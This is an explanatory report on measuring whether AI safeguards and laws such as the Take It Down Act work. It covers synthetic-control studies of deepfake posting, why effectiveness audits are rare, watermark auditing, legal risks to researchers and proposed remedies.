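A national law usually takes effect everywhere on the same day, which leaves no part of the country to compare. Researchers can then build a comparison from several series that the law should not affect. This is called a synthetic control:

estimated Y₀ = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

Each X is the weekly count in one comparison series, and each w is its weight. No weight can be negative, and together they add up to 1. A computer chooses the weights that best reproduce the affected series before the law. In this invented example, an equal mix of two forums does so perfectly:

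| Posts per week | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison forum X | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| Comparison forum Y | 120 | 150 | 180 | 190 |
| Half X and half Y | 100 | 120 | 140 | 150 |
| Affected forum | 100 | 120 | 140 | 170 |

The estimated effect is 20 extra posts a week. Neither forum alone would have been a good comparison, because one was growing too slowly and the other too fast.

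A synthetic control needs a long record from before the law and several comparison series. It assumes that the law doesn't affect those series, that nothing else disrupts them, and that a mix of them that matched the outcome before the law would have kept matching it if the law hadn't passed. The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because the mix is matched only to the past of one series, whereas random assignment makes two groups alike even in ways nobody has measured.

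### The Take It Down Act and three forums

The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and it became law on 19 May. Publishing intimate images without consent became a federal crime immediately, but platforms had a year to set up a removal process. On 5 May 2025, a week after the House vote, MrDeepfakes shut down, saying a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn service. Nobody has confirmed whether the law contributed to the shutdown.

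Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as a single event and used synthetic controls to see whether people posted fewer sexual deepfakes on other sites afterward. They counted weekly posts on three sites from November 2024 to September 2025, which gave them 23 weeks of data after the vote. They named only 4chan, to avoid sending visitors to the other two.

Website A is a large forum for sexual material with a section called "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes". Its rules allow only depictions of adults with some public profile, so nearly everything in the section shows a real person. Website B lets users tag their own posts, and the researchers studied the tags "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". On 4chan they chose the "Adult Requests" board, where users ask others to find or make pictures. They judged 86.1% of a random sample of 1,000 opening posts to be requests for sexual deepfakes,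 mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

The comparison series in each case was a weighted mix of other pornographic sections of the same site, so a gain or loss of visitors across the whole site should have affected both the deepfake section and its comparison.

To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers ran a placebo test. They pretended that the law had targeted each comparison section in turn, built a synthetic control for it, and calculated:

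R = average squared gap after the vote / average squared gap before the vote

R is large if a section followed its synthetic control closely before the vote and departed from it afterwards, in either direction. The researchers then ranked the deepfake section's R against those of the other sections. If it is the largest of the N values, the p-value is 1/N, which is the chance of ranking that high if the vote had made no difference.

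Only ten boards were left in the 4chan test, so its p-value could not fall below 0.10, however large the change. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count the 4chan result as significant because its p-value was the lowest possible.

| Section | Posts per week above or below expected | Rank of R | p-value | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
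| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Website A, "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes" | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 | 0.021 |

The increase on Website A was about half the section's average weekly posts over the whole study. On 4chan it was about a third, and for "AI-generated" posts on Website B it was a little over a tenth. The number of newly active contributors was also higher than expected, by 111 a week on Website A and 11 on Website B.

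The 4chan figure of 3,294 extra posts includes replies, so the number of extra requests would be much smaller. The board had about 12 posts per thread, which would make roughly 280 extra threads, about 240 of them requests for deepfakes.

### How much of this the law caused

The study provides good evidence that posting on these forums did not collapse after the vote. Five of the seven posting and contributor series it tested came first in their placebo rankings, which is hard to attribute to chance. The paper also states that the law's passage "caused" some of the increases, but the study's design can't establish that.

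The vote and the closure came only a week apart and could have had opposite effects. If the closure sent 900 posts a week to Website A and the law deterred 163, the result would be the observed rise of 737. The study therefore can't rule out that the law deterred some posts.

Migration from MrDeepfakes is also unlikely to explain the whole rise. That site had 48,734 posts over its seven years, or about 134 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times as many. Migration could explain more of the rise than this comparison implies if MrDeepfakes was much busier near the end or if its users posted more after moving.

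Better image generators could have caused the rise in deepfake posts. They would lead people to post more deepfakes without affecting the sections for real photographs and videos, so the synthetic control would miss their effect. The placebo test shows that the deepfake section departed from its comparison, but not why. If better tools alone would have added 1,000 posts a week, the vote and the closure together might have prevented 263 of them, and the study would still have reported a rise of 737.

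The timing on Website A supports this suspicion. Posts there began to rise relative to the comparison in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote and seven before MrDeepfakes closed. The researchers repeated the analysis as if the event had happened on 16 March, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap hardly changed, at 763 posts a week, but R rose from 79 to 635, which suggests that the break came in March. The closure can't have caused a rise that started before it, but users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one.

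An incident took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April 2025, and the vote came three days after the outage ended. The "Adult Requests" board was below its synthetic control before the outage and rose above it afterwards, which may only mean that its users returned faster than those of other boards. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) opened on 10 June, in the middle of the study period, but an investigation of the whole site should have affected the comparison boards too.

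The law may have affected the comparison sections too. The Act also bans publishing real intimate images without consent, and some of those sections probably contained them. If the law deterred people from posting there, the synthetic control would fall, and deepfake posts would seem to rise even if their number stayed the same. Conversely, if former MrDeepfakes users also posted in the comparison sections, they would have raised the synthetic control and hidden part of the increase in deepfake posts.

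Website B's results are the hardest to interpret. The "AI-generated" tag can include pictures of people who don't exist, which have no identifiable victim. The "Fakes" tag, for images altered to look like somebody else, and the "Celebrities" tag show no significant change. Users choose the tags themselves, so some may have started to avoid these two because they draw attention to a real person.

Some users knew about the law. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of posts on 4chan and Reddit from June to November 2025, quotes one user who compared the Act with British law and concluded that people in Britain were "safe for now". This fits Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's view that users were aware of the law but not deterred by it. However, anyone the law had scared away would no longer have been posting.

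The study also ended almost eight months before platforms had to remove anything, so it did not test the 48-hour rule. It tested a new criminal ban, the expectation of enforcement and the loss of one website.

### Evidence since the removal duty began

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of the removal duty's effect that uses a comparison group. Most of the available evidence concerns what platforms and officials have done. Indicator checked 16 platforms and app stores for reporting forms and found that all but Apple's had some way to report sexual deepfakes by the deadline. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty, opened a website for complaints about platforms, which it announced in May (FTC, 2026). It also warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which can produce a fake nude from an ordinary photograph. According to the FTC,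 penalties can reach $53,088 per violation.

Prosecutors have also closed websites. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* reports that the first two domains seized under the Act, in June 2026, had been used to publish hundreds of thousands of images and videos. Greig (2026), in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, reports that a New York prosecutor seized 12 more in September. Those 12 sites had hosted AI-generated videos of more than 1,200 people.

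*Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by the American campaign group NCOSE, correctly treats the June seizures, the warning letters and a first conviction as signs that the law is being enforced. Seizing a site may considerably benefit the women shown on it, but a count of seizures doesn't measure how many of the same files are still available elsewhere. Complaint numbers would be ambiguous too, since they could rise because platforms ignore requests or because more victims have heard of the complaint website, which the FTC was still publicising in September in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

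There are some signs that activity moved to another board after 4chan closed "Adult Requests" in May 2026. Open Measures, in *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, searched the site's "Technology" board for 41 terms related to making AI images and found more than 36,000 posts between 20 May and 8 September. Discussion increased in late June and spiked in early August, partly because some users wanted to make sexual images on their own computers.

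That evidence is suggestive but weak. The published count starts only after the closure, so it can't show how much people discussed these tools before. Many of the posts were about harmless uses, and the release of a popular new model could also cause a spike. It is also unclear whether the Act led 4chan to close the board. *4chan Sends Hilarious, Hamster-Filled Reminder* (Brown, 2026) reports that Ofcom had fined the site £520,000 two months earlier. If users did switch to making pictures privately, victims may still be better off than when strangers posted the results in public, but a count of images wouldn't measure that difference.

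People can also change the kind of image they post. In August, Maiberg (2026, *Subtlefakes*) reported that slightly altered AI images of people who had not consented were spreading on X. If such images are too mild to count as intimate under the Act, a study that counts only explicit images would make a switch to them look like a success.

A better estimate is possible because some measurements predate the duty. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) describes a study by Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale, who examined 400 web addresses in February and March 2026. They found 88 sites that hosted sexual deepfakes, including 38 dedicated to them. Researchers could now check how many of the 88 are still online. They would also have to repeat the original search, because a count limited to those 88 could only fall, even if new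 sites had opened.

An earlier audit of X could provide the baseline for a difference-in-differences estimate of the Take It Down Act's effect. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that X removed AI-generated nudes far more quickly when researchers filed copyright complaints than when they reported the images under its non-consensual nudity policy. The Act did not change copyright law, so copyright complaints can serve as the comparison. If a new audit found that X had become much faster at handling nudity reports but not copyright complaints, the Act's removal duty would be a likely cause. However, copyright removals were already quick and have less room to improve, so a general improvement in moderation could be mistaken for an effect of the law.

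Faster removal can also lead to more wrongful removals. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, the large fines and the immunity for mistaken removals encourage platforms to delete whatever anyone reports. She worries especially about trans people, sex workers who post their own pictures, and political speech. An evaluation would therefore have to count wrongful removals. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies to include removal requests under the Act in their transparency reports. Those reports would be more useful if they also gave the number of rejected and reversed requests.

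### A test for a new label

Suppose a video platform plans to move its AI label from the description onto the video itself to slow the spread of deceptive fakes. It could launch the new label in 20 of 40 countries, chosen at random, and in the other 20 three months later. This design combines random assignment with difference-in-differences.

The outcome should be shares of deceptive AI videos per 1,000 views. Fact-checkers would identify those videos from unlabeled copies, so that the label couldn't influence their judgment. They should include videos that the platform failed to label, because otherwise the count would miss fakes whose makers had stripped the metadata. Many fakes circulate in more than one country, so the researchers could often compare shares of the same video with and without the new label.

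If shares fell from 20 to 17 per 1,000 views in the first group and from 20 to 19 in the second, the estimated effect would be −2. That is about 11% below the 19 expected without the new label. Before the launch, the platform and the researchers should agree on the smallest reduction that would make the label worthwhile. With a minimum of 10%, they could read the results like this:

| Estimated change in shares | 95% range | Verdict |
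|---|---|---|
| −15% | −19% to −11% | The label slows fakes on this platform |
| −3% | −8% to +2% | Failure, because a 10% reduction is very unlikely |
| −9% | −20% to +2% | Inconclusive, so the test needs more time or more countries |

The range for the third result includes both zero and a 20% reduction, so it doesn't show that the safeguard failed. A survey in the same countries should measure whether people have become less willing to believe genuine videos.

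To check for displacement, the researchers would search for the same fakes on other platforms in all 40 countries. If the new label prevents 10,000 shares on the first platform but the countries that have it see 6,000 extra shares elsewhere, the net reduction is only 4,000 shares. A 15% reduction would then shrink to 6%, and the label would fail the standard agreed before the launch.

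## Why effectiveness audits are rarely done

A large video platform could run a randomised test of a new label, since it decides who sees the label and records every share. But platforms report how many AI labels they have applied, not what effect the labels had. Outside audits of real products have also mostly measured compliance.

### How rare they are

Nobody appears to have counted effectiveness audits of AI safeguards, but surveys of related research suggest that there are few. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability produced between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems of AI in use, such as misinformation, persuasion or medical advice. The companies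 increasingly focused their research on work done before release.

Not every paper about misinformation tests a safeguard, so the share that tested one in use is probably even smaller. But the survey left out newsrooms and campaign groups, and it ended before they did most of their audits.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports developers published when releasing a model with 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scored the detail of their evaluations on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly). The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the outside evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the study's design, since developers scored zero for every subject they left out, while the outside papers were chosen because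 they covered at least one. The study also looked at models before anyone had built them into a product, so it provides evidence about who evaluates AI but doesn't test whether safeguards work.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, describes monitoring after release as "largely absent". That probably understates what companies do in private, because they can buy from a growing market of monitoring tools. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes that market and what it lacks. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

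Experts who took part in discussions for a NIST report agreed that somebody needs to monitor AI systems in use, but the report calls best practices, validated methods and common terms "nascent". One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The term "AI incident" has no clear definition, and each public database of incidents uses its own criteria, so a rise in one can't confirm a rise in another. Incident reports also tend to miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people, which is the kind that many labels and disclosure laws are supposed to reduce. The NIST report records what experts said and doesn't measure how often each problem stops a study.

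Without agreed criteria, two careful audits of the same data can reach opposite conclusions. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica and the developer were using different definitions of fairness, and neither could determine from the data which one to use.

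### What outsiders can and cannot check

Vadlamani and colleagues also describe what different auditors can usually see. A company's own staff can examine the model, its training and its records. Contracted auditors and regulators typically see part of this, while independent researchers and users see only the product's inputs and outputs.

Nemecek and colleagues sorted the disputed statements about one safeguard, Claude's watermark, by what it would take to settle each one.

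| What it would take | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that anyone can use | Whether watermarked text contains hidden characters | Nothing, and outsiders have checked |
| The provider's cooperation | Whether the watermark makes Claude's answers worse | Answers from the same model with and without the watermark |
| New institutions | Whether Anthropic could trace a text to a customer through its keys | An accredited auditor who can inspect how the company assigns keys |

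Outsiders can test some claims only in part. Anyone can test whether the published watermarking method harms prose, as researchers did on two open models, but testing it on Claude requires Anthropic's help.

Compliance audits are more common largely because outsiders can do them without a platform's help. To audit AI labels, for example, anyone can post 100 AI images and count how many get labeled. To find out whether the labels reduced sharing, a researcher needs the platform's records and, ideally, its agreement to show the label to some users and not others. Checking whether the fakes moved to other platforms requires comparable data from several companies.

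Safeguards against AI-generated child sexual abuse material are even harder for outsiders to test. *Position* (2026) lists assessing those already in use as an open problem. One possible measure is to trace material in circulation back to the model that made it, since a model with strong safeguards should rarely be the source. That would require platforms to cooperate, and according to *Position*, companies may have little incentive to give researchers the access they need.

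Nemecek and colleagues propose five requirements for watermarks:

- The provider releases matched outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that shows its score instead of only a verdict.
- It discloses how strong the watermark is and whether it switches off for predictable text.
- Accredited auditors inspect the keys, the detector has published error rates, and people can dispute a result without relying on the provider alone.
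- Everyone uses a shared test, with separate results for each language and type of content.
- All providers' detectors accept text through a common interface.

A provider could meet the first two on its own. Producing matched outputs takes little more than changing a setting, and detectors already calculate a score before reducing it to a yes or no. The researchers conclude that the evidence is missing because of "a decision rather than a limitation". Their conclusion is persuasive for quality tests, but less so for unlimited access to a detector.

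Together, the five requirements would show how well a watermark performs and whether it has side effects, but it would still take a study of readers to show whether fewer people mistake AI text for human writing.

### Lawsuits, account bans and visas

Audits can also put the auditor at risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that AI companies' terms of service often prohibit research into safety and trustworthiness, which exposes researchers to account bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules.

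Some companies gave researchers partial protection at the time. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Meta and Anthropic protected research into traditional security flaws, but they alone decided who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the institute's proposal.

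Platforms have also taken researchers to court. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Defending such a case can take up months of a small organisation's time, even if it wins.

In December 2025 the US government barred five Europeans from the country: CCDH's chief executive Imran Ahmed, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and two leaders of the German organisation HateAid (PBS, *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they had advanced foreign governments' censorship campaigns against Americans and US companies. That month the government also extended the policy to permanent residents, who could face deportation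 for work related to disinformation (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*).

The Knight First Amendment Institute represents a coalition of researchers that sued in March 2026 over a Trump administration immigration policy. Its case page, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, says that some researchers have cut back their work or withdrawn from public advocacy. The government disputed that the coalition had suffered any injury, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al*. On 14 July, Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. The institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026) quotes his finding that the policy's concept of "foreign censorship" covers a substantial amount of research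 and reporting.

It is hard to measure how much research these threats have prevented, because there is usually no record of a study that nobody started. The threats haven't stopped everyone. CCDH, for example, published its estimate of Grok's sexualised images the month after the government barred its chief executive. But a foreign doctoral student in the United States has more to lose than an established organisation with lawyers.

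Legal risk poorly explains the shortage of effectiveness audits in particular, though it plausibly reduces the number of audits of every kind. Compliance tests often use fake accounts or collect posts automatically, which can break a platform's rules, while an experiment that shows labels to paid volunteers needs no permission from a platform. If legal risk were the main obstacle, compliance tests should be rarer than effectiveness audits.

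### Credit for the launch, risk in the measurement

Companies get much of the credit for a safeguard when they announce it. Ofcom, for example, welcomed X's restrictions on Grok before anyone had tested them. A later study adds little to that credit if it finds that the safeguard works, but it can lead to bad press, lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny if it finds that the safeguard doesn't.

Suppose a good result is worth G to the company, a bad one costs it L, and q is the chance of a good result. If reputation were all that mattered, the company would agree in advance to publish only if:

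q > L / (G + L)

If a bad result would hurt a company four times as much as a good one would help, committing in advance to publish makes sense only if the company is more than 80% sure the result will be good. A company that was 70% sure its label worked would prefer not to commit. It might run the test privately, since either result would help its engineers, and decide afterwards whether to publish. Outsiders can't treat its silence as proof of a bad result, because they don't know whether it ran a test.

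Reuel and colleagues anonymously interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews can't show how common that attitude is, but scores for environmental reporting also suggest that incentives matter. On a scale from 0 to 3, the scores averaged 2.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022, and 0.18 for the 11 models from the same quarter of 2025. The two groups came from different mixes of developers, which may account for some of the fall. Developers already knew how to measure electricity use, so a lack of technical ability doesn't explain it. Another interviewee said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies didn't want to look bad.

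Companies sometimes publish unflattering results. When OpenAI introduced a text watermark to comply with EU rules, it disclosed that its detector finds far fewer watermarks in Romanian than in Spanish. This fits the first interviewee's remark about regulation.

Governments have a similar incentive, because legislators also get credit for passing a law. New York City's consumer department declined to research why so few people complain about hiring software, although the research might have shown that its enforcement was missing most violations.

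### Laws that ask for an action, not a result

Most of the laws discussed so far require specific actions from companies. An employer has to publish an audit, the provider of an AI generator has to mark the generated files, and a platform has to remove an image within 48 hours. None requires the company to find out whether hiring became fairer, fewer people were deceived or victims suffered less.

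Laws have good reason to require companies to mark AI-generated files without requiring that the marks change what people believe. A company can't control whether people believe a picture, and a court can establish much more easily that a mark is missing than that it failed to change anyone's mind. But a law can require a study without punishing a company for the result, as New York City did when it ordered research into how hiring tools affect employees.

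Auditors can lack evidence even when the law requires developers to report failures. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. If a company reports that a filter failed and then deletes the relevant logs, nobody can later work out how long the filter had been failing.

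### Missing baselines and changing products

To estimate a safeguard's effect, researchers usually need to know how much harm there was before the safeguard was introduced. Participants in NIST's workshops asked whether anyone had recorded such baselines. A platform can easily save a month of share counts before it launches a label, but if it doesn't, outsiders may never be able to reconstruct them.

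Missing baselines are a smaller problem where old material stays public. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could count deepfake posts from months before Congress acted because the forums or their archives still had them. This method works badly for private messages and for posts that platforms have since deleted.

Products may also change before a study ends. Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels on Americans in late 2023 and published the results in 2025, by which time Meta had introduced one label and then reworded it. Some of the delay comes from research institutions. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops said that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

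If a company changes a product at random moments, every T months on average, the chance that it stays the same throughout a study lasting t months is:

P = e^(−t/T)

If changes come every six months on average, a one-month study has an 85% chance of finishing before the next change, a three-month study 61%, and a one-year study 14%. Rapid change is therefore a serious obstacle for academics who need a year, but not for a platform that can assign users at random and get an answer in a month. A platform can also delay a redesign until the test is over.

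### How much cost explains

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes evaluations as taking a lot of time and resources, and participants in NIST's workshops complained about the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring". Continuously monitoring a product with millions of users is probably expensive, especially when people have to check the results.

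Cost may explain why so few people repeat audits every quarter or run them in Romanian. But some of the most informative work on labels came from Indicator's journalists and a master's student, so cost can't explain why nobody has audited a given safeguard that anyone can test with a free account.

Effectiveness audits cost outsiders much more. Suppose a new label reduces shares of deceptive videos from 20 to 17 per 1,000 views. For an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the number of views needed in each group is:

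7.85 × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.017 × 0.983) / 0.003² ≈ 32,000

The estimate of 32,000 views assumes that the views are independent, so the real number would be higher. An outside team would have to recruit thousands of volunteers, show each of them several videos and hope they behave as they do at home. The platform could collect 32,000 views from a single popular fake, but it would need many fakes to be confident that the result applied to others.

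An AI system's operator can run an effectiveness audit cheaply but has reasons not to publish it, while those who would publish one can't afford it or can't get the data. This combination of access and incentives best explains why effectiveness audits are rarely done even though compliance audits are.

### The companies' case

Some companies already test their safeguards. Google tested its watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, a much larger test than an outsider could have arranged. The test shows that a company can divide live traffic between two versions of a product and measure the difference.

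The same study shows why private testing isn't enough. Google reported only aggregate results, so nobody else could check them. Nemecek and colleagues add that Google tested the setting designed to leave the probability of any single response unchanged, so finding no difference in ratings was mathematically expected. The study also measured whether the watermark made answers worse, but not whether it provided its intended benefit.

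Privacy is a better reason to withhold data. Activity logs can contain personal information that a company may not legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers often require confidentiality. But an effectiveness study rarely needs anyone to read the logs. Outsiders can write the analysis, the company can run it on its own computers, and both can publish the totals. Someone then has to verify that the company ran the analysis as written.

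Companies also argue that publishing results can help abusers. This is convincing for the exact wording that gets past a chatbot's filter, or for a detector that lets people check whether they have removed a watermark, but weak for most summary figures. Someone who wants to post an unlabelled fake learns little from knowing that Instagram labels 60% of AI images, since they can upload one and see whether it is labelled. Nemecek and colleagues argue that disclosing a text watermark's settings wouldn't make the watermark easier to remove, because effective removal methods, such as paraphrasing, don't rely on those settings.

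Some evidence supports the reply that early failures are temporary, since Instagram labelled a far larger share of test files in September 2026 than in March. An auditor who published only the March figure in October would have been unfair to Meta. But the likely improvement is known only because outsiders tested twice, and Reuters' second round of tests on Grok showed that some early failures persist. A company that expects a safeguard to improve could state the date by which it should work and invite an audit then.

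### Remedies on trial

Legal protection for auditors is the easiest remedy to introduce, because companies can offer it without waiting for legislation. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, has written a standard promise for companies to adopt, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from terms of service that would hinder it and agrees not to sue. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account.

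The promise in HackerOne's statement covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A researcher who posts an OpenAI image on Instagram to test the label would need Meta's protection, even if OpenAI had adopted the statement. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that safe harbours protect researchers who follow published rules from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of ten US state bills on advanced AI had a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research.

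Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers approved by a national regulator the right to request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. The permitted purposes include assessing the "adequacy, efficiency and impacts" of measures against systemic risks, and the Act names prominent marking of deepfakes as one such measure. A researcher could therefore request weekly share counts by country from before and after a label changed, and use difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of the change.

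The right covers only data that a platform already has, so researchers can't make the platform assign labels at random or record something it never measured. The platform can also ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. A standalone image generator may fall outside the law. Access can also depend on enforcement. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

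The EU's voluntary code of practice now requires some of the watermark testing that Article 50 leaves out. According to *Watermarking*, signatories must test whether their marks survive paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attacks, and document the results. They must also make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, which would partly provide the common interface that Nemecek and colleagues want. Signatories may restrict a text detector to verified experts while it remains unreliable. These provisions all concern whether software can find the mark, so a provider could follow the code fully without learning whether watermarking benefits anyone.

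Accredited auditors could examine what companies won't show the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American listed companies. Accreditation wouldn't be enough by itself, because under New York's hiring law some employers paid for an independent audit and then didn't post it. An auditor's finding is much more useful if the company can't choose whether it is published.

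Regulators can also demand evidence of effectiveness. The clearest trial of this approach so far is in Canada, where X and xAI have promised the Privacy Commissioner quarterly reports and annual independent audits. Such demands work best if the regulator and the company agree beforehand on which outcome to measure, which group to compare against and when to publish. Otherwise the company can report whichever figure improved. The regulator also has to treat an honest negative result more leniently than a missing one, or companies will have good reason to design studies that can't find anything.
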